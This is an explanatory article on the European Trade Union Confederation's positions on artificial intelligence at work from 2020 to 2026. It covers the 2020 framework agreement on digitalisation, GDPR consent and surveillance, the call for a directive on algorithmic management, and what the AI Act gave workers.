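# The European Trade Union Confederation's policy on artificial intelligence, 2020 to 2026

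## The ETUC and its 2020 agreement with employers on digital technology

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) is the main trade union body at European Union level. Its members are national trade union confederations and European federations of unions in particular sectors, which it says represent 45 million workers. The ETUC deals with the EU institutions and EU-level employers' organisations, and does not bargain over wages. It took positions on artificial intelligence at work before the EU had any AI law.

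Those positions come from its Executive Committee, in which the member organisations sit. The committee adopts resolutions setting out what the ETUC's officers are to ask for, and decides whether to continue negotiating with employers. In December 2012 it ended talks on working time because it judged the employers' final offer unbalanced, according to Eurofound, the EU's research agency for living and working conditions. Its resolutions don't bind employers or governments, so to make its demands binding the ETUC needs either an agreement signed by the employers or a law.

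### Two routes to a rule

Under Article 154 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the European Commission must consult the social partners (the recognised organisations of workers and employers) twice before it proposes a law on social policy, first on the possible direction of EU action and later on the content of the proposal. During either consultation, the social partners can tell the Commission that they would rather negotiate with each other. They then have nine months to do so, or longer if the Commission agrees.

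Article 155 covers agreements between the two sides, including those they begin on their own initiative. If both sides request it, the Commission can propose that the Council, where national ministers sit, give an agreement legal force across the EU. Agreements on parental leave and part-time work became directives this way in the 1990s. A directive sets results that each member state must achieve through its own law. The signatories' national members carry out all other agreements themselves, by the methods customary in their country. *The European Framework Agreement on Digitalisation* (Battista, 2024) places the 2020 agreement in this second group, since the two sides started it themselves and left their own members to carry it out, with no EU institution involved in either step.

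Both kinds of agreement need the employers' consent. Without it, the EU can still pass a directive if the Commission proposes one and majorities in the Parliament and among the governments support it.

Within a company, much also depends on whether workers' representatives can block a decision. A right to information lets them learn what management plans. Consultation adds the right to give a view, but management can then proceed as it likes. Under co-determination, certain decisions need the representatives' agreement. A German works council, which a company's employees elect to represent them, has this power over technical equipment that monitors conduct or performance. If the council and management cannot agree, an arbitration board decides. In collective bargaining, unions and employers negotiate an agreement on pay or working conditions, and a union's strength depends largely on what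 its members could do if the talks fail.

Haipeter (2024) gives Deutsche Telekom as an example of co-determination. Its group works council and management have reached several agreements on digital technology since 2016. For AI, they developed a manifesto, a digital roadmap and a more flexible form of company agreement on IT. Consultation can give workers much less influence, especially when it comes late. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, argue that workers who hear of a system shortly before it is installed have no real influence over it, and that bargaining has to cover its design as well as its introduction.

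### What the ETUC said about AI in early 2020

The ETUC argued in *AI - Humans must be in command*, a statement published before the Commission's white paper of February 2020, that ethical principles for AI "should be legally binding". It wanted rules specific to the workplace because protecting workers requires a different approach from protecting consumers. Employees usually agree to data processing under pressure, for example, and the ETUC held that such consent cannot count as informed. It asked for data protection at work beyond the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, and for a reversed burden of proof in liability cases. It also wanted unions to be informed and consulted while a technology is still being planned.

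The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body in which unions and employers both sit, had already used the title's phrase "human-in-command" in 2017, when it called for such an approach to AI. The phrase broadly means that people, not machines, make decisions about workers and are responsible for those decisions. The ETUC added that workers must be able to "opt out from the human-machine", but did not explain what that would involve in practice.

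When the Commission presented its plans on 19 February, the ETUC (2020) welcomed the commitments on privacy and safety and asked that the social partners have seats on the bodies that would shape and monitor AI.

### The agreement of June 2020

The ETUC negotiated with employers from June 2019 to March 2020, finishing just before the first Covid lockdowns. In June 2020 it signed the European Social Partners Framework Agreement on Digitalisation with three employers' bodies: BusinessEurope, which groups national business federations; SMEunited, for crafts and small firms; and CEEP, since renamed SGI Europe, for providers of public services. The agreement covers the public and private sectors, including work through online platforms where national rules recognise an employment relationship.

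According to the ETUC's *European Social Partners Framework Agreement on Digitalisation Interpretation Guide* (2022), which sets the agreed text beside the union's commentary, the employers cared most about agreeing on a process, while the ETUC cared most about a list of issues. The final agreement included both.

The process has five stages, for management and workers' representatives to go through together:

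1. They explore the subject and build enough trust to discuss it openly.
2. They map the benefits and risks of a technology for skills, working conditions, work relations and the organisation of work.
3. They agree on a digital strategy with goals for the enterprise.
4. They adopt measures, with pilots where useful, a timetable, resources and a clear division of responsibilities.
5. They monitor the results, and the circle can begin again.

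Workers' representatives are to have the facilities and information they need throughout. The process has no step for handling disagreement, and the agreement offers no remedy if talks stall at the third stage and the employer installs the system anyway. One clause expressly reserves "employers' prerogatives" over the organisation of work. The ETUC's commentary on that clause mentions only the joint interest in adapting.

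The first of the agreement's four subjects is skills and jobs. When an employer requests training directly linked to its digital transformation, the employer pays for it, or the parties follow their collective agreement or national practice. The agreement also lists avoiding job losses as one objective of digital strategies, which the ETUC considered a key win.

The section on "modalities of connecting and disconnecting" was among the last the negotiators finished, because they struggled over any explicit mention of a right to disconnect. They left the right out of the heading and wrote instead that a worker "is not obliged to be contactable" outside working hours.

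On AI, the agreement states that human control over machines "should be guaranteed in the workplace". It does not define that control, but Battista usefully interprets it to mean that people supervise the system and choose whether, and how, to delegate a decision to it. The agreement's measures include checks against unfair bias and a risk assessment before deployment, which covers psychological safety and cognitive fatigue as well as physical harm. Employers should tell people when they use AI to recruit, evaluate, promote or dismiss them, and an affected worker can request human intervention or contest the decision. The GDPR already gave people a right to human intervention in fully automated decisions with serious effects. The agreement's clause also covers AI that only assists a manager, but it is less binding. The ETUC's commentary lists "the right to have a human make a decision" among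 the principles, but the agreed text contains no such right.

The agreement's provisions on surveillance are less substantial and do not ban any monitoring technique. The agreement warns that monitoring individuals can compromise their dignity, and notes that Article 88 of the GDPR lets collective agreements set more specific rules on employees' data. It says employers should tie data collection to a concrete and transparent purpose and should not gather data "simply because it is possible".

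The agreement lists most of this under "measures to be considered", so a negotiator could consider these measures, reject them and still comply.

The signatories' national members had until 22 June 2023 to implement the agreement. The members were to report each year, with a full report in the fourth year, and any signatory could request a review after five years. The ETUC accurately calls implementation "binding for all member organisations", but the obligation falls on federations and confederations. The agreement gives a worker no claim against an employer unless a collective agreement or national law provides one. Within weeks of the signing, the ETUC's Executive Committee adopted a resolution on AI and data that called for binding rules.

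### What the members did with it

The yearly reports are long tables in which national organisations describe their own activities. Battista, who studied the reports for 2021 and 2022, found no entry from France, Italy, Slovenia, Slovakia or Lithuania in either year, and none from Germany or Sweden in 2022. He called this probably the agreement's first failure, because countries were meant to learn from one another and several of those missing had long traditions of industrial relations. In the third joint report of the ETUC, BusinessEurope, SMEunited and SGI Europe (2023), however, the entries for Italy and Germany each run to several pages, while those for Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain and Sweden share a single page.

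It is hard to say how much of the reported activity the agreement caused. In the first report, *Implementation of the ETUC/BusinessEurope/SMEunited/SGI Europe Framework agreement on Digitalisation* (2021), Austria listed its new law on working from home, which the government had negotiated with the national social partners. In the third, Belgium reported collective agreements on disconnecting from work in 29 sectors or subsectors and 340 more in individual companies. But federal rules required companies with at least 20 employees to have such arrangements if their sector had none. Denmark pointed to workplace cooperation committees whose duties already resembled the process in the European agreement.

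Elsewhere the work had barely begun. Cyprus had translated the agreement and drafted an accompanying policy statement, but both were still under review in the third year. The Bulgarian partners found the text "a bit complex" for people who negotiate collective agreements, and added that few workers in the country have such agreements. The ETUC lists seminars that the signatories held to support implementation from October 2023 to April 2024, after the deadline had passed.

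Of the topics Battista traced, AI received the least attention. Most initiatives concerned digital skills, followed by the right to disconnect, and he describes attention to AI in the workplace as embryonic. Austria was an exception. Its social partners backed a guide to human-centred AI, and a research project there mapped how companies monitor their staff. Belgium's National Labour Council reported in 2023 that it would "soon begin reflections" on AI and algorithms. According to the joint website of the ETUC, BusinessEurope, SGI Europe and SMEunited, a final report was due in 2024 and would be published there once adopted.

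TUNED and EUPAE's *SDC CGA Framework agreement digitalisation* (2022), a sectoral agreement between unions and employers in central government administrations, has separate clauses on telework, data protection and AI. The ETUC (2026) cited this agreement as proof that some employers also see the importance of legally binding standards when it replied to the Commission's consultation on its planned Quality Jobs Act.

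### The telework talks

In June 2022 the four signatories tried the stronger form of agreement, signing a work programme in which they promised to negotiate a binding text on telework and the right to disconnect for the EU to turn into a directive, according to Agence Europe's *European social partners commit to a binding agreement on right to disconnect*. This subject had given them the most trouble in 2020.

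The talks ended on 9 November 2023, when BusinessEurope reportedly said that it could not approve the compromise, as the journalist Piel (2023) wrote. The ETUC says that the employers' organisations withdrew at the final stage after 13 months, and it has cited the episode ever since as a reason for the Commission to legislate. (Other accounts give anything from a year to 15 months.)

The employers were divided over the text. EUROGIP's *Teleworking and the right to disconnect* (2023) names BusinessEurope and SMEunited as the two that rejected it, reportedly because national laws differ too much. BusinessEurope accepted a share of the responsibility and said it had wanted a deal "that would work for all companies, of all sizes", according to Agence Europe's *BusinessEurope accepts share of responsibility for failure of negotiations* (2023). The public-service employers were disappointed. Their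 general secretary, Valeria Ronzitti, said in SGI Europe's *EU Social Dialogue* (2023) that they had been ready to put the proposal to a vote, and urged the Commission to draw on the compromises already reached.

The Commission then opened its own consultation. BusinessEurope replied that existing law on working time and health and safety could deal with any problems, and offered to discuss new negotiations on some points. The ETUC refused because talks between the two sides had already failed once, according to Nordic Labour Journal's *ETUC says no*. Another round would have delayed any directive, and the employers could have walked away again at the end.

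### Evidence on consulting workers

Unions argue for a say over technology partly on grounds of rights and partly because they claim consultation gives better results for everyone. The most direct test of that claim is a small laboratory experiment in three German manufacturing firms, reported in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025), an OECD working paper. Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers, and the participants worked with a simulation of such a system. Changes to the simulation affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed how the system should be designed, and agreed on a design that, in their own judgement, kept the productivity gains and made the work better.

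That is encouraging, but the result is the participants' assessment of a simulated system, and it comes from only three firms in one industry and one country. Milanez asks for further studies with more participants, in other sectors and countries. The firms were also German, and managers in Germany negotiate knowing that the works council can often withhold its consent, so the experiment provides little evidence about consultation where representatives have no such power.

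Broader but weaker evidence comes from the OECD's surveys of employers and workers in manufacturing and finance in seven countries, reported in *The impact of AI on the workplace*. The surveys also link consultation with better outcomes for workers, but firms that consult may be better employers in other respects. Martin Krzywdzinski of the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin concedes in heise's *AI Turbo in Operation* that talks with a works council can slow the introduction of a system, but he considers the delay worthwhile.

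British call centres illustrate what can happen when employers consult workers' representatives too late. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, report that 81.3 per cent of the telecoms and finance workers they surveyed face constant voice recording, typically with software that scores the emotion in a call. Workers felt less negative about the tools where managers could correct the software's mistakes and staff could challenge a score. But their representatives often heard about a system only after the company had decided to adopt it, and had little say over its use in pay or discipline.

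## The July 2020 resolution on AI and data

On 2 July 2020, ten days after the ETUC signed its agreement with employers, its Executive Committee adopted the *Resolution on the European strategies on artificial intelligence and data* (2020). Employers had no part in writing it, so it shows the unions' aims more plainly than the agreement does. The ETUC's officers were to use the resolution while the Commission drafted its first laws on AI and data.

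### The Commission's plans and the pandemic

The European Commission had published two plans on 19 February. In a white paper on AI, which set out options for legislation for consultation, it proposed binding requirements only for "high-risk" AI. A system would normally count as high-risk only if significant risks were likely in its sector, such as healthcare or transport, and the particular use was also risky. A hospital's appointment software would meet only the first condition. But AI used for recruitment, or in "situations impacting workers' rights", would count as high-risk in any sector. High-risk systems would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight, and be checked before they went on the market. For all other AI, the Commission suggested a voluntary quality label.

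The other plan, the European data strategy, was meant to get more data shared and reused. The Commission also wanted to make it easier for people to donate their data for the public good, which it called "data altruism". The ETUC suspected that companies would use some of this data for commercial purposes, and worried about surveillance of people in a weak position, such as employees.

Meanwhile, governments were introducing apps to trace coronavirus infections. The ETUC objected that some apps switched tracing on by default and that information about the data was hard to find. It also feared that people would get used to such tools, and that employers would go on using them to control staff after the pandemic. It therefore wanted a democratic debate before any emergency surveillance rules, and a time limit on them. (The resolution also complains that the GDPR does not apply to non-European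 providers of video calls. In fact it covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU.)

### High-risk status, audits and liability

The ETUC welcomed the special treatment of AI at work, but asked for a wider definition of high-risk that covered all employed people and included AI affecting working conditions and career prospects. The wider definition matters because software can make a job worse without infringing a legal right, for example by setting a faster pace in a warehouse within legal working hours.

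The ETUC also wanted unions to take part in the design, deployment and monitoring of these systems. The Commission had offered to consult the social partners, alongside consumer groups, companies and researchers. In *Commission's AI policy*, an editorial for the service workers' federation UNI Europa, Roethig (2020) likewise complained that the white paper did not reflect the importance of talks between unions and employers.

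Some of the technical demands were poorly worked out. The ETUC wanted an independent body to audit "all algorithm-based decisions that have an impact on workers". This is unworkable if taken literally, because one shift-planning program can make thousands of such decisions a week. Elsewhere in the resolution, the ETUC also asked for audits of algorithms "in relation to their purpose", which an auditor could carry out.

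The resolution also demanded "free access to the source code" before an employer introduces a system, without specifying who should have that access. The Commission wanted to protect trade secrets. Ponce Del Castillo (2020) doubted that workers would learn enough from the code. In *Labour in the age of AI*, a paper for the ETUC's research centre, the European Trade Union Institute, she argued that code often does not show what a system is for, and that Uber could run fair and transparent algorithms and still treat its drivers as commodities. She thought it more useful to know whom a system targets, what trade-offs its designers made and how it makes its predictions.

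The ETUC wanted employers to bear the burden of proof in liability claims because, when software causes damage, the employer or the supplier often holds the evidence. Someone who seeks compensation usually has to prove the damage, the fault or defect, and the link between them. The European Commission also recognised this difficulty and asked for views on whether to adapt national rules on proof for damage caused by AI.

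The resolution says that liability should rest on "developers, coders, AI designers and business", and never on the AI system itself. It is strange for a union body to include coders, since many of them are employees, and the ETUC did not explain whether they would be personally liable. The Commission later proposed an AI Liability Directive, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The ETUC strongly criticised that decision in *Artificial Intelligence for Workers, Not Just for Profit*.

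### Why an employee's consent counts for little

Under the GDPR, an employer needs a lawful ground for using personal data. Consent is one of six grounds, but it is valid only if the person gives it freely. Employees depend on their employer for a living and rarely feel able to refuse, so the employer can rarely rely on their consent.

Regulators had already accepted this argument. In 2017 the Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, wrote that consent "cannot and should not be" the legal basis for most uses of employees' data. The ETUC repeated this almost word for word. The European Data Protection Board, which replaced the working party, gave examples in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). Employees can hardly respond freely when their employer asks to monitor them by camera, but they can when a film crew wants to film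 part of the office and anyone who objects gets an equivalent desk elsewhere.

Where an employer does rely on consent, the ETUC proposed that the consent should "only be valid if supported by a collective agreement". The employer would have to renew it over time and whenever it wanted to use the data for a new purpose. Requiring a collective agreement makes sense because a union can refuse on behalf of the whole workforce, with much less fear of the consequences than one employee would have.

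However, the proposal would affect few cases, because employers mostly use other legal grounds, which do not require anyone's agreement. They need some data to pay wages under the contract and some to comply with tax law. They can justify monitoring by a "legitimate interest" if it is necessary and proportionate. In these cases the ETUC relied mainly on prior information and consultation. It also wanted workers' representatives to have "a key role in deciding" how employers use and share the data, but it did not propose a right of veto.

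Article 88 of the GDPR, *Processing in the context of employment* (2016), offers a way to go further. The agreement with employers had cited its provision on collective agreements. Member states can also legislate under it, and the GDPR's preamble expressly mentions conditions for employee consent, so the ETUC's proposal would fit within existing law. But no country has to use Article 88. Mondaq's *Will there ever be consistent rules under or beyond Article 88 GDPR* describes it as a compromise that remained after the Commission gave up on harmonised employment rules and the Parliament failed to add minimum standards. According to Oxford Law Blogs, protection is fragmented as a result. The ETUC regretted that neither of the Commission's plans mentioned Article 88.

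Two later rulings limited what governments, unions and employers can do under the article. During the pandemic, the German state of Hesse allowed schools to stream lessons with the consent of pupils or their parents, but did not ask for the teachers' consent. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-34/21* (2023) held that national rules under Article 88 must add specific protection for employees and cannot merely repeat the GDPR.

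In *MK v K GmbH* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered an agreement between a German company and its works council on the personnel software Workday. The agreement listed the data that the company could transfer to its parent's server in the United States. The works council's chairman claimed that the company had also sent his pay details, tax number and marital status. According to LexBlog, the court ruled that such agreements must respect the GDPR's general principles and that judges can review them in full. A collective agreement can therefore set extra conditions for consent, as the ETUC wanted, but cannot make forced consent valid.

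Article 22 of the GDPR, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, also gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone, if the effects are legal or similarly significant. The ETUC gave the example of Amazon, whose software, it said, dismissed warehouse workers without a human decision. But the article has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises or to which the person explicitly consents. Employment is a contract, so the first exception may apply, and the exception for consent again raises the problem of pressure. Article 22 also does not apply if a manager genuinely reviews the software's recommendation before deciding.

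The ETUC wanted every algorithm-based decision to be explainable, which would help workers in those cases too. It asked the Commission only to guarantee the existing Article 22 right at work, and did not propose removing the exceptions.

### The ban on intrusive surveillance

The ETUC called for a ban on intrusive surveillance technology, including facial recognition and other biometrics, predictive analytics, and chip implants. It would allow biometrics only in exceptional situations specified by law or a collective agreement. The Commission had classed remote biometric identification as high-risk, which would permit its use under certain conditions.

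The ETUC named Article 9 of the GDPR, which covers especially sensitive data, as the legal basis for the ban. Article 9 suits facial recognition because it already prohibits using biometric data to identify people, with exceptions that include explicit consent. The ETUC's version would allow only exceptions made by law or collective agreement. Article 9 is less suited to predictive analytics, which may need only ordinary data such as delivery times and log-in records. The resolution also does not define "intrusive", so it is unclear which predictive tools the ban would cover.

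### Control by whom?

"Human remains in control" was to apply to workers and managers alike, but the ETUC never defined control. The European Commission had already listed four forms of human oversight in the white paper: a person approves a result before it takes effect, a person can review it afterwards, a person can stop the system while it is running, or the designers build limits into it. The choice matters to an employee facing dismissal, because the first form requires a manager to approve the dismissal, while under the second the employee could lose the job before anyone reviews the case.

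Others wanted more than oversight of individual decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the European Economic and Social Committee's press release on its 2017 opinion, rapporteur Catelijne Muller said people should also command "if, when and how AI is used". Ponce Del Castillo wanted workers to make the final decision, with the machine providing input.

The lack of a definition is a bigger problem because the resolution includes both workers and managers. A manager who can override a scheduling program controls it, but the people whose shifts it sets do not. Nurses and hospital managers may also disagree about whether to follow a program's advice, and the resolution does not settle whose view should prevail. An employer could give all the control to managers and say, with some justification, that humans remained in charge. The resolution also does not repeat the ETUC's earlier demand that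 workers be able to opt out.

The resolution comes closest to setting a firm limit in its passage on precaution, where the ETUC calls automated decision-making "inappropriate to resolve issues relating to both individual and collective labour relations". This would presumably stop an employer from letting software settle a grievance, but the ETUC stated it as an opinion, not as a proposed rule.

### Precaution and the "innovation principle"

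The precautionary principle allows authorities to act against a serious possible harm before the evidence is certain. It comes from environmental law, and Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes it part of the EU's environmental policy. The ETUC wanted to apply it to automated decisions that could harm workers. Suppliers would have to show that a workplace system was effective and met transparency rules before selling it. In its statement before the white paper, the ETUC had also rejected letting companies release untested products, a practice it attributed to financial regulation.

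Opponents of this approach often invoke an "innovation principle". Ponce Del Castillo traces the term to the European Risk Forum, which she describes as a lobby platform for the chemical, tobacco and fossil fuel industries, and to a letter that 12 chief executives sent to the heads of the EU institutions in 2013. By 2019 the Commission was defining the principle as a tool for designing legislation that "creates the best possible conditions for innovation to flourish".

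The case for the principle doesn't depend on who invented it. A rule made before anyone understands the harm has immediate costs and uncertain benefits, and the costs are hardest on small firms. Delay can also hurt workers if the delayed product would have made a dangerous job safer. The European Commission reasoned similarly in the white paper, without using the term. It wanted to avoid disproportionate burdens on smaller companies and to limit legal changes to "clearly identified problems for which feasible solutions exist", whereas precaution is meant for problems that nobody has clearly identified yet.

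The ETUC replied that the innovation principle has "no legal value", while precaution is in the treaty. It argued that precaution can guide innovation, and that clear rules give businesses certainty. It also asserted that "there is no evidence that precaution hinders innovation".

The legal point is fair, but it has no bearing on whether precaution slows innovation. The ETUC cited no research on that question, and its claim is hard to believe as a general rule. Testing takes time and money, and it will keep some products off the market, which is partly its purpose. The same resolution describes Europe as "lagging far behind the USA and Asian countries" in AI, which employers could quote against stricter rules. The ETUC would have had a stronger argument if it had said that precaution is worth some lost innovation where people cannot refuse a technology, as they usually cannot at work.

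The ETUC had also not settled what the precautionary principle required. In February, its confederal secretary Isabelle Schömann said the principle meant the Commission's strategy should "restrict its actions to high risks". This is an odd reading, because the principle is designed for risks of unknown size.

### Legislation "and/or" collective agreement

In the resolution, the ETUC called on the Commission to "enact new EU law". The Commission's plans left much to codes of conduct and technical standards, and the ETUC objected to letting companies with a financial interest in AI regulate it. It argued that ethical guidelines had "little to no practical added value".

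The ETUC had been more favourable to such guidelines a year earlier. Its confederal secretary Thiébaut Weber was the only trade unionist in the expert group that wrote the EU's ethics guidelines for AI. He called them "a good basis" in the ETUC's *Workers voice in Commission report on artificial intelligence*, published in April 2019. The two positions are compatible, since the ETUC now wanted to include those guidelines in a binding framework. Ponce Del Castillo explained that voluntary texts were not enough because there were already about 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, and corporate codes of conduct generally lacked independent monitoring and sanctions.

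The ETUC accepted that binding rules could come "via legislation and/or collective agreement", and insisted that an EU framework respect national labour market models. That demand matters especially in Denmark and Sweden, where unions and employers settle by agreement much of what other countries regulate by law. In countries where collective agreements cover few workers, however, rules set by agreement would protect few people.

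A directive can deal with this problem because a government may let unions and employers implement it by agreement if both sides ask, but must still guarantee the required results for everyone. The ETUC's request for EU law that countries would implement through legislation or collective agreements fits that model. But the ETUC did not specify a directive, and at this stage it wanted workplace rules to be part of a general EU framework on AI.

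## The December 2022 call for a directive on algorithmic systems at work

The Commission proposed its general law on AI, the AI Act, in April 2021, but the ETUC's Executive Committee concluded that the Act could not protect workers. On 6 December 2022 the committee adopted a resolution calling for a separate directive on algorithmic systems at work. In the resolution, the ETUC (2022) called the Commission's draft "more than disappointing from the workers' point of view".

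### Why the ETUC gave up on the AI Act

The AI Act deals with AI mainly as a product. Most of its duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The draft Act classed software for hiring, promotion and dismissal as high-risk, as the white paper had promised, but let the provider assess its own system and certify that it complied. The ETUC wanted an outside body to do this, with unions involved. Its officers' draft resolution had criticised self-assessment without proposing an alternative, and this proposal appeared only in the adopted text.

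The ETUC also objected to how the Act's requirements would be set out in detail. Technical standards translate the general legal requirements into practical terms, as Wolters Kluwer's *The EU’s AI Act* explains, and private standards bodies write them. The ETUC complained that companies can "buy influence" in these bodies. It takes part in European standardisation but has no vote on the texts.

The draft AI Act gave workers no rights to information or consultation. It required providers to explain a high-risk system to its user, but at work the user is the employer.

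The most serious objection concerned the legal basis. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU harmonise national rules so that goods and services can move freely, but it excludes rules on the rights and interests of employees. The ETUC would have accepted this basis for a law that only governed the sale of AI. But the draft also governed its use, and the first recital referred to preventing member states from restricting that use "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation". An employer could have argued that a German works council's veto over monitoring software was a national restriction on the use of AI, and that the regulation did not authorise it. The ETUC feared the same for national rules on health and safety.

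This fear was reasonable, although the outcome was far from certain. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not bind anyone by itself, and it would be odd if a law that cannot regulate workers' rights could remove them. Still, the Court of Justice might have taken years to settle the point. The argument about Article 114 also meant that amendments could never turn the AI Act into the law the ETUC wanted, so the ETUC needed a separate law with a different legal basis.

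### What the directive would require

The ETUC chose Article 153, under which the EU can set minimum requirements on working conditions, health and safety, and the information and consultation of workers. It took the Commission's 2021 proposal for a Platform Work Directive as its starting point. That proposal had rules on algorithmic management, but only for work through digital platforms, and the ETUC pointed out that large online retailers use similar systems in their warehouses. (The resolution actually says the new law should build on the "Posting of Worker Directive", evidently by mistake.)

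The ETUC wanted the directive to cover systems with and without AI. This makes sense, because a simple formula that marks anyone with three late arrivals for dismissal can do as much harm as a machine-learning model. It also avoids disputes about what counts as AI. But the ETUC's definition covered any system that handles workers' data and affects their employment, which would include an ordinary payroll program. The resolution had no exemption for small firms or trivial systems, although Article 153 itself requires the EU to avoid burdens that would hold back small businesses.

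Most of the proposed duties depend on collective rights. Ponce Del Castillo and Taes explain this approach in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Law* by pointing out that an employer can instruct, monitor and discipline workers, and that labour law tries to offset that power, partly through consultation and bargaining. The ETUC therefore repeated its view that an employee's consent is not enough, and wanted a collective agreement instead.

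### A contact centre buys call-scoring software

The ETUC gave the example of software that judges the mood of contact-centre staff from their conversations. Such software does not account for an agent whose relative has just died. In a hypothetical case, a company wants to buy a program that records calls and scores each agent on speed, use of the script and tone of voice, and the scores will count in annual reviews.

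Under the ETUC's proposal, the company would have to involve the workers' representatives before it bought anything. It would owe them a clear account of:

- the data on which the supplier trained the program
- the data the program processes, and how
- where, why and for how long the company stores the data, and who has access
- which jobs the program affects, and how their demands and stress would change
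- any training staff need, and the time for it
- new risks to mental or physical health
- whether the program discriminates.

Workers' representatives could use the answers more easily than the source code the ETUC had demanded in 2020, and they could have an expert check the answers at the company's expense.

The company and the representatives would then assess the effects on working conditions, fundamental rights and equality. They might find that the program misunderstands agents with a strong regional accent and gives them lower scores. The company would have to repeat the assessment regularly after installing the program.

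The tone score would be illegal, because the ETUC wanted to prohibit employers from collecting data on workers' emotional state. It also wanted to prohibit algorithmic monitoring in general, unless the employer proved a justified interest and reached an agreement with a union or other workers' representatives. The company might show that it needs to check the quality of its service. The union might accept scores for a sample of calls if the company deletes the recordings after a month and never records conversations between colleagues. If they could not agree, the company could not use the program to monitor staff. The 2020 resolution had not proposed such a veto.

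Suppose an agent gets a poor rating because the program counted long silences against her. Under the ETUC's proposal, her supervisor would have to decide the rating himself, using criteria agreed with the union, and a "mere reference to the result of a software" would not be a sufficient reason. If he listened to the calls, learned that she had been waiting while customers looked for their contract numbers, and raised the rating, the company could not punish him for overriding the program. Without this protection, it is safer for a supervisor to accept a doubtful score than to overrule it and be wrong. The ETUC also wanted employers to train these supervisors, give them real authority and counter automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily.

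Court cases in Amsterdam show why the human's role in a decision matters. Uber drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts under Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions made by software alone. According to Ponce Del Castillo and Taes, the district court rejected most of the drivers' claims in 2021, partly because staff had intervened in the process. In 2023 the appeal court found too little evidence of human intervention and decided for the drivers. Under the ETUC's proposal, a company could not defend a decision merely by showing that an employee had approved it.

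The agent could also take her case to an independent complaints body. The resolution is less clear about what she could do herself. Its summary says workers should have the right "to check and revise algorithmic decisions", which, read literally, would let her change her own rating. The main text more sensibly refers to redress to correct possible bias. The resolution would also let representatives demand changes to a program already in use, but it does not say what happens if the employer refuses.

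### Which demands could pass by majority

For most subjects under Article 153, a directive needs the approval of the Parliament and a qualified majority of governments. Rules on the termination of employment contracts and on the collective representation of workers, including co-determination, need unanimous approval from governments. Article 153 excludes pay, the right of association, strikes and lock-outs. The resolution does not discuss these limits.

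| Demand | Subject in the treaty | Vote among governments |
|---|---|---|
| Facts for representatives, consultation, paid experts | Information and consultation | Majority |
| Impact assessments | Working conditions, health and safety | Majority |
| Ban on collecting data about emotions | Working conditions, data protection | Majority |
| Protection for managers who overrule software | Working conditions | Majority |
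| Human decision on dismissal | Working conditions or termination | Probably majority |
| Criteria agreed with the union | Co-determination | Probably unanimity |
| Monitoring only by collective agreement | Working conditions or co-determination | Disputable |

The best evidence that majority votes would be enough is the European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*. The EU passed it by the ordinary legislative procedure, using its powers over working conditions and data protection. It contains versions of the first five demands, including a rule that only a person may decide to end someone's contract. That rule presumably did not need unanimity because it governs how a platform makes the decision and does not change national dismissal law. The EU did not need the employers' consent either. The Commission consulted the social partners twice, and when they did not agree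 to negotiate, the EU went ahead.

The demand on monitoring could be classed as either co-determination or a rule on working conditions. A law that simply gave works councils the right to approve or reject software would be co-determination, and a single government could block it. But the ETUC proposed a ban with exceptions by collective agreement. The Working Time Directive, which did not need unanimity, uses the same method by setting minimum rest periods that unions and employers can vary by agreement. Opponents could reply, with some justification, that a ban on almost all monitoring software would in effect give unions a veto. A narrower ban, for example on monitoring outside working hours, would be easier to defend as a rule on working conditions.

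The exclusion of pay is less of an obstacle. The Court of Justice has interpreted it as preventing the EU from interfering directly in pay, for example by setting its level. The EU could not set the bonus for a good call score, but it could require the company to explain how the score affects the bonus. Platforms already have to disclose the main factors their systems use to set earnings.

### A legal minimum and national bargaining

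Unions in Denmark and Sweden have reason to be cautious about any detailed directive. Article 153 meets some of their concerns, since countries can keep stricter rules and leave implementation to unions and employers. The Platform Work Directive goes further by letting member states allow collective agreements to replace its provisions on consultation and on health and safety, provided the agreements respect workers' overall protection. Agreements can add detail to its rules on transparency, human oversight and review of decisions, but cannot weaken them. This division is sensible because countries can differ in how unions and managers consult each other, while every worker keeps the right to an explanation.

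The ETUC's rule on monitoring would cause more difficulty in workplaces with no union or works council, because the employer would have nobody to make an agreement with and so could not use monitoring software at all. Some employers might then recognise a union. Others might set up an obedient staff committee, because the resolution also accepts agreements with "workers' representatives" and does not say how independent they must be.

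### What the AI Act gave workers

The final AI Act of 2024 addressed the ETUC's fear about national labour law. Article 2(11), as quoted in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets the EU and member states keep or adopt laws on employers' use of AI that are "more favourable to workers", and allow more favourable collective agreements. The draft had lacked this explicit authorisation, which protects a works council's veto over monitoring software. The clause also leaves room for a later EU directive. But it covers only employers' use of AI, so a country could not use it to make suppliers change how they design their products. The labour law scholar Cristofolini also considers the Act a minimum framework that leaves room for better rules, though she finds ambiguities and loopholes in it.

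The ETUC got a smaller concession on its complaint about information. Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives that they will be subject to it, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The Act does not require the employer to supply anything like the ETUC's list of facts, pay for an expert or consult anyone, though duties to consult under other laws remain in force, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 92* confirms. Employers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This is close to what the ETUC wanted, except that the Act does not protect those people from reprisals.

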